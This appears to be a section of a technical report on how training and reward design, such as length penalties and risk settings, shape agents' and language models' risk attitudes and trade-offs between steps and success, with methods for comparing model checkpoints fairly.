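In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) made agents risk-averse by changing what the agents experienced in training. Each agent chose between two urns of ten marbles. One held marbles of a single colour, and the other usually held a mixture. A green marble earned 1 point, a red one lost 1 point and a white one earned nothing.

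During training, the program drew several possible outcomes and used the agent's own estimates of their value to pick one. To make an agent risk-averse, it favoured the outcomes that the agent valued less. The full formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(bV), where V is the agent's estimate and b is the risk setting, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If b is −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles yields a red one 88% of the time. The researchers used an approximation from a limited number of draws, which makes the distortion milder.

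In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the draws were fair. Agents with a setting of −1 mostly chose the white urn, and those with higher settings took more risks. This happened both when agents saw the urns' full contents and made one choice, and when they had to learn the contents over 20 draws. In the second version, choices settled after about eight draws.

These agents behaved as if they disliked risk, but they had also learned that mixed urns turn out worse than their contents suggest. Such distorted odds affect an agent's choice in an equal-reward trial, whereas an expected-utility agent's attitude to risk does not, as an earlier section showed. If success is worth 1 point, failure is worth nothing and b is −1, the formula turns a 95% chance into 87% and an 80% chance into 60%. The gap grows from 15 percentage points to about 28, so the agent would accept almost twice as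 many extra steps for the safer option.

A language model trained on tasks that fail more often than their descriptions imply could learn to expect failure more often than the stated odds suggest. It would then work harder than those odds justify, which would look like failure aversion. Asking each version of a model to estimate the odds itself can help show whether training changed its beliefs about the odds or the weight it gives to failure.

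### Risk attitudes at different stages of training

A base model has learned to continue text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and may then train it to reason or to specialise in a subject. Wang and colleagues, whose prediction test is described in the previous section, compared models from these stages. They first gave each model a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, and gives a higher score for choosing longer odds. They also repeated the survey with prompts that encouraged caution or boldness.

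The table shows each model's score with a neutral prompt, the difference between its scores with bold and cautious prompts, and how often the best utility function predicted its choices between new gambles.

| Model | Risk score | Difference between prompts | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 9.8 | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 27.5 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 9.9 | 60.1% |
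| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 20.2 | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 28.7 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 8.4 | 73.7% |

The instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than their base models, though all six scores fall in the survey's "average" range. Instruction tuning changed the other two columns more, making the models' choices easier to predict and the models much more responsive to a request for caution or boldness. A developer who compared only the neutral scores would conclude that this training had little effect.

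The scores measure risk attitude only roughly. In the sample question, the riskiest option also has the highest average payoff ($5,000), so a model that chose only by average payoff would seem willing to take risks.

Wang and colleagues describe the further-trained models as aligned with human feedback and conclude that utility functions fit their choices poorly. But one is a mathematics model and the other learned from the output of a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The fit could also be poor because a model's choices are close to random, which no function would predict well, rather than because it follows a complicated rule. The researchers note that reasoning models sometimes got stuck while reasoning and never gave an answer.

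The same caution applies to the shift towards risk neutrality across generations of GPT models, because successive generations differ in more than one stage of training.

### Training a model towards a chosen attitude

Wang and colleagues also trained the six models to choose as a particular utility function would, with targets ranging from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking. Showing a model up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, worked much better. The trained models matched between 84.6% and 98.3% of the target's choices on new gambles. Some choices in the test were random by design, so the target function itself could match only 94.3% to 99.9%.

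When the researchers offered four gambles instead of two, the models matched 71% to 94% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire about risks in everyday life, the model trained to seek risk gave bolder answers about money, but training made less difference to answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. The comparison is imperfect because a questionnaire records what a model reports about itself, but it suggests that what a model learns from gambles for money applies mostly to that kind of gamble.

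*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives a more exact account of how far training can move a model. The researchers valued each investment portfolio as follows, with the return and standard deviation in percent:

value = expected return − b × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

A higher b means more risk aversion. Across the 12 models, b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, with Llama-3.1-8B at about 0.009. To train the two copies of the Llama model described in the previous section, the researchers calculated the difference in value between the two portfolios in each pair under the target. They converted this difference into the log-odds the model should assign to the two answers.

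The copies came very close to their targets of 0.0045 and 0.0001. Compared with a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 10%, one with a standard deviation of 30% would have to return about 20% for the original model to rate the two equally. It would have to return 14% for the first trained copy and 10.1% for the second.

These large changes show that a developer can directly set a model's exchange rate between two quantities. But the training and the estimates both used portfolios, so the match doesn't show whether the copies would be less cautious about anything else. It also doesn't show what happens when a model learns from a reward for finished work and nobody specifies the exchange rate.

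The same study found that irrelevant details can change how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.920. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.122, roughly a fifteenfold change in the odds. Experiments that compare two versions of a model should therefore give both the same number of options. Otherwise, an effect of the format could be mistaken for an effect of training.

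### How a reward could set an exchange rate

Developers can discourage long answers by deducting from the reward for every token or step the model uses, or by limiting how many it can use. Each method gives the model a different reason to save steps. The table shows the average training reward for A, B and a hard task that takes 40 steps and succeeds 30% of the time, assuming that failed attempts take as many steps as successful ones.

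| Training reward | A (20 steps, 95%) | B (8 steps, 80%) | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 for success, minus 0.02 per step | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| 1 minus 0.02 per step for success, 0 for failure | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 1 for success within 25 steps | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 for success within 15 steps | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 for success within an unstated limit, anywhere from 10 to 50 steps | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

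If the reward depends only on success, the agent should always choose the option with the better odds. A useless check doesn't lower its reward, so it has no incentive to stop checking. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for each step makes an extra step worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. The penalty also makes the expected reward for the hard task negative, so an agent that can give up immediately for a reward of zero should do so.

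If only successful attempts lose points for length, the agent should still try the hard task. The earlier test, which halves both chances of success, can distinguish the two kinds of penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the halving should make an agent switch from A to B if its training penalised every attempt, but the agent should stay with A if only successful attempts were penalised.

Under a fixed limit, steps carry no penalty until the agent reaches the limit, and no improvement in the odds justifies going over it, so the limit doesn't set an exchange rate between steps and the chance of success. An agent trained with a stated limit of 15 steps might choose B in training and A as soon as the limit rises to 25. If the limit varies and the agent doesn't know it, each extra step adds to the risk of running out. The agent can then learn to prefer short options even though its training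 never penalized steps directly.

An agent would make these choices if it had fully learned to maximise its training reward, but real training may teach a simpler habit. For example, the coding agent that Ding and colleagues trained always tested first, whatever the penalty for testing. Also, if training penalises long work but never offers a choice between two described options, a model could learn to write shorter answers without learning to pick the shorter option.

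### Why shorter work is not enough evidence

Developers can easily measure a model's success rate and average number of steps before and after training with a penalty. Suppose the average falls from 20 steps to 12 and the success rate falls from 90% to 88%. The model loses 2 percentage points of success and saves 8 steps, or 0.25 points per step, but this ratio may not be its new exchange rate.

However, the calculation compares two different models, and the trained one may have learned a more efficient way to work. The developer needs to know what success rate the trained model would have with 20 steps. If the rate stays at 88% when the model is required to take 20 steps, it was giving up no success by taking fewer. If the rate rises to 94%, the model was giving up 6 points to save 8 steps, so its exchange rate is at least 0.75 points per step.

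An equal-reward trial avoids the problem by offering the same model both lengths with known odds of success. No published study appears to have run such trials on a language model before and after training with a length penalty.

### Comparing checkpoints fairly

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in training. To test the effect of a length penalty, a developer could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks for the same time, one with the penalty and one without. Suppose the original model gives up 0.4 percentage points of success to save a step, the copy trained with the penalty gives up 1.1, and the other copy gives up 0.6. The penalty then accounts for 0.5 points of the first copy's 0.7-point rise, and the other 0.2 points come from the training both copies received.

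Every checkpoint should answer the same pairs of options, with the same wordings, in both orders and at the same temperature. A base model may not recognise a chat format, so the prompt should be one that all the checkpoints can complete. Early checkpoints will probably choose more erratically, which is a reason to compare exchange rates rather than the raw coefficients of the logistic model. Each checkpoint also has to pass the dominance check. Otherwise, an improvement in the model's ability to interpret the odds will look like an increase in the weight it gives them.

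If the agent does real work, its odds of success will change as its ability grows. Suppose 12 extra steps raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points early in training but by only 5 later. A model that requires at least 1 point per extra step throughout training will switch from the long option to the short one.

The developer should therefore measure the odds and the number of steps again at each checkpoint. The random draw described earlier can make the odds equal across checkpoints, but it can't raise a checkpoint's success rate from 70% to 95%. The developer can instead use simpler tasks or lower all the odds, for example to 65% and 50%. Under the additive model, the 15-point gap should have the same effect at these lower odds.

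### A general disposition or a memorised policy

A checkpoint that chooses B after training may have learned an exchange rate between steps and the chance of success, or it may have learned a rule that leads to the same choice on the training tasks. The table compares an agent that gives up 2 points to save a step with two agents that follow simple rules. The second rule is to choose the best odds available within 15 steps.

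| Options | 2 points per step | Always the shorter option | Best odds within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 95%, or 8 at 80% | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| 13 steps at 95%, or 8 at 80% | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| 20 steps at 95%, or 12 at 60% | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |
| 14 steps at 85%, or 8 at 80% | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |

Choices on the first pair don't distinguish the three agents, but choices on the other three pairs do. Mao and colleagues' choice of deserts is a useful model for selecting new values. Most of their test sizes fell between sizes the agents had seen in training, while 16, 18 and 20 were beyond the training range. An agent that has memorised its training examples may do well on the sizes within that range and badly on those beyond it.

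Changing only the numbers in the choices still tests only one type of work. If the penalty applied to programming tasks, the developer should also offer choices about looking up facts or sorting records, and measure the odds separately for each. If the exchange rate rises from 0.4 to 1.1 points per step for programming but stays at 0.4 for the other tasks, training has changed how the model approaches programming, much as training on gambles mainly changed models' answers about money. A rise on all the tasks would be better evidence of a general disposition.

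A model that misjudges the effort or risk of failure on unfamiliar tasks may also seem not to carry over its exchange rate between the two, so the developer should ask for its estimates of both for those tasks too.

Finally, a single pair of trained copies may differ by chance. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents for each risk setting, and a developer could similarly repeat the training several times. Testing three or four penalty sizes would also help. If the exchange rate rises steadily with the penalty, and repeated runs with the same penalty give similar rates, the penalty is the likely cause.
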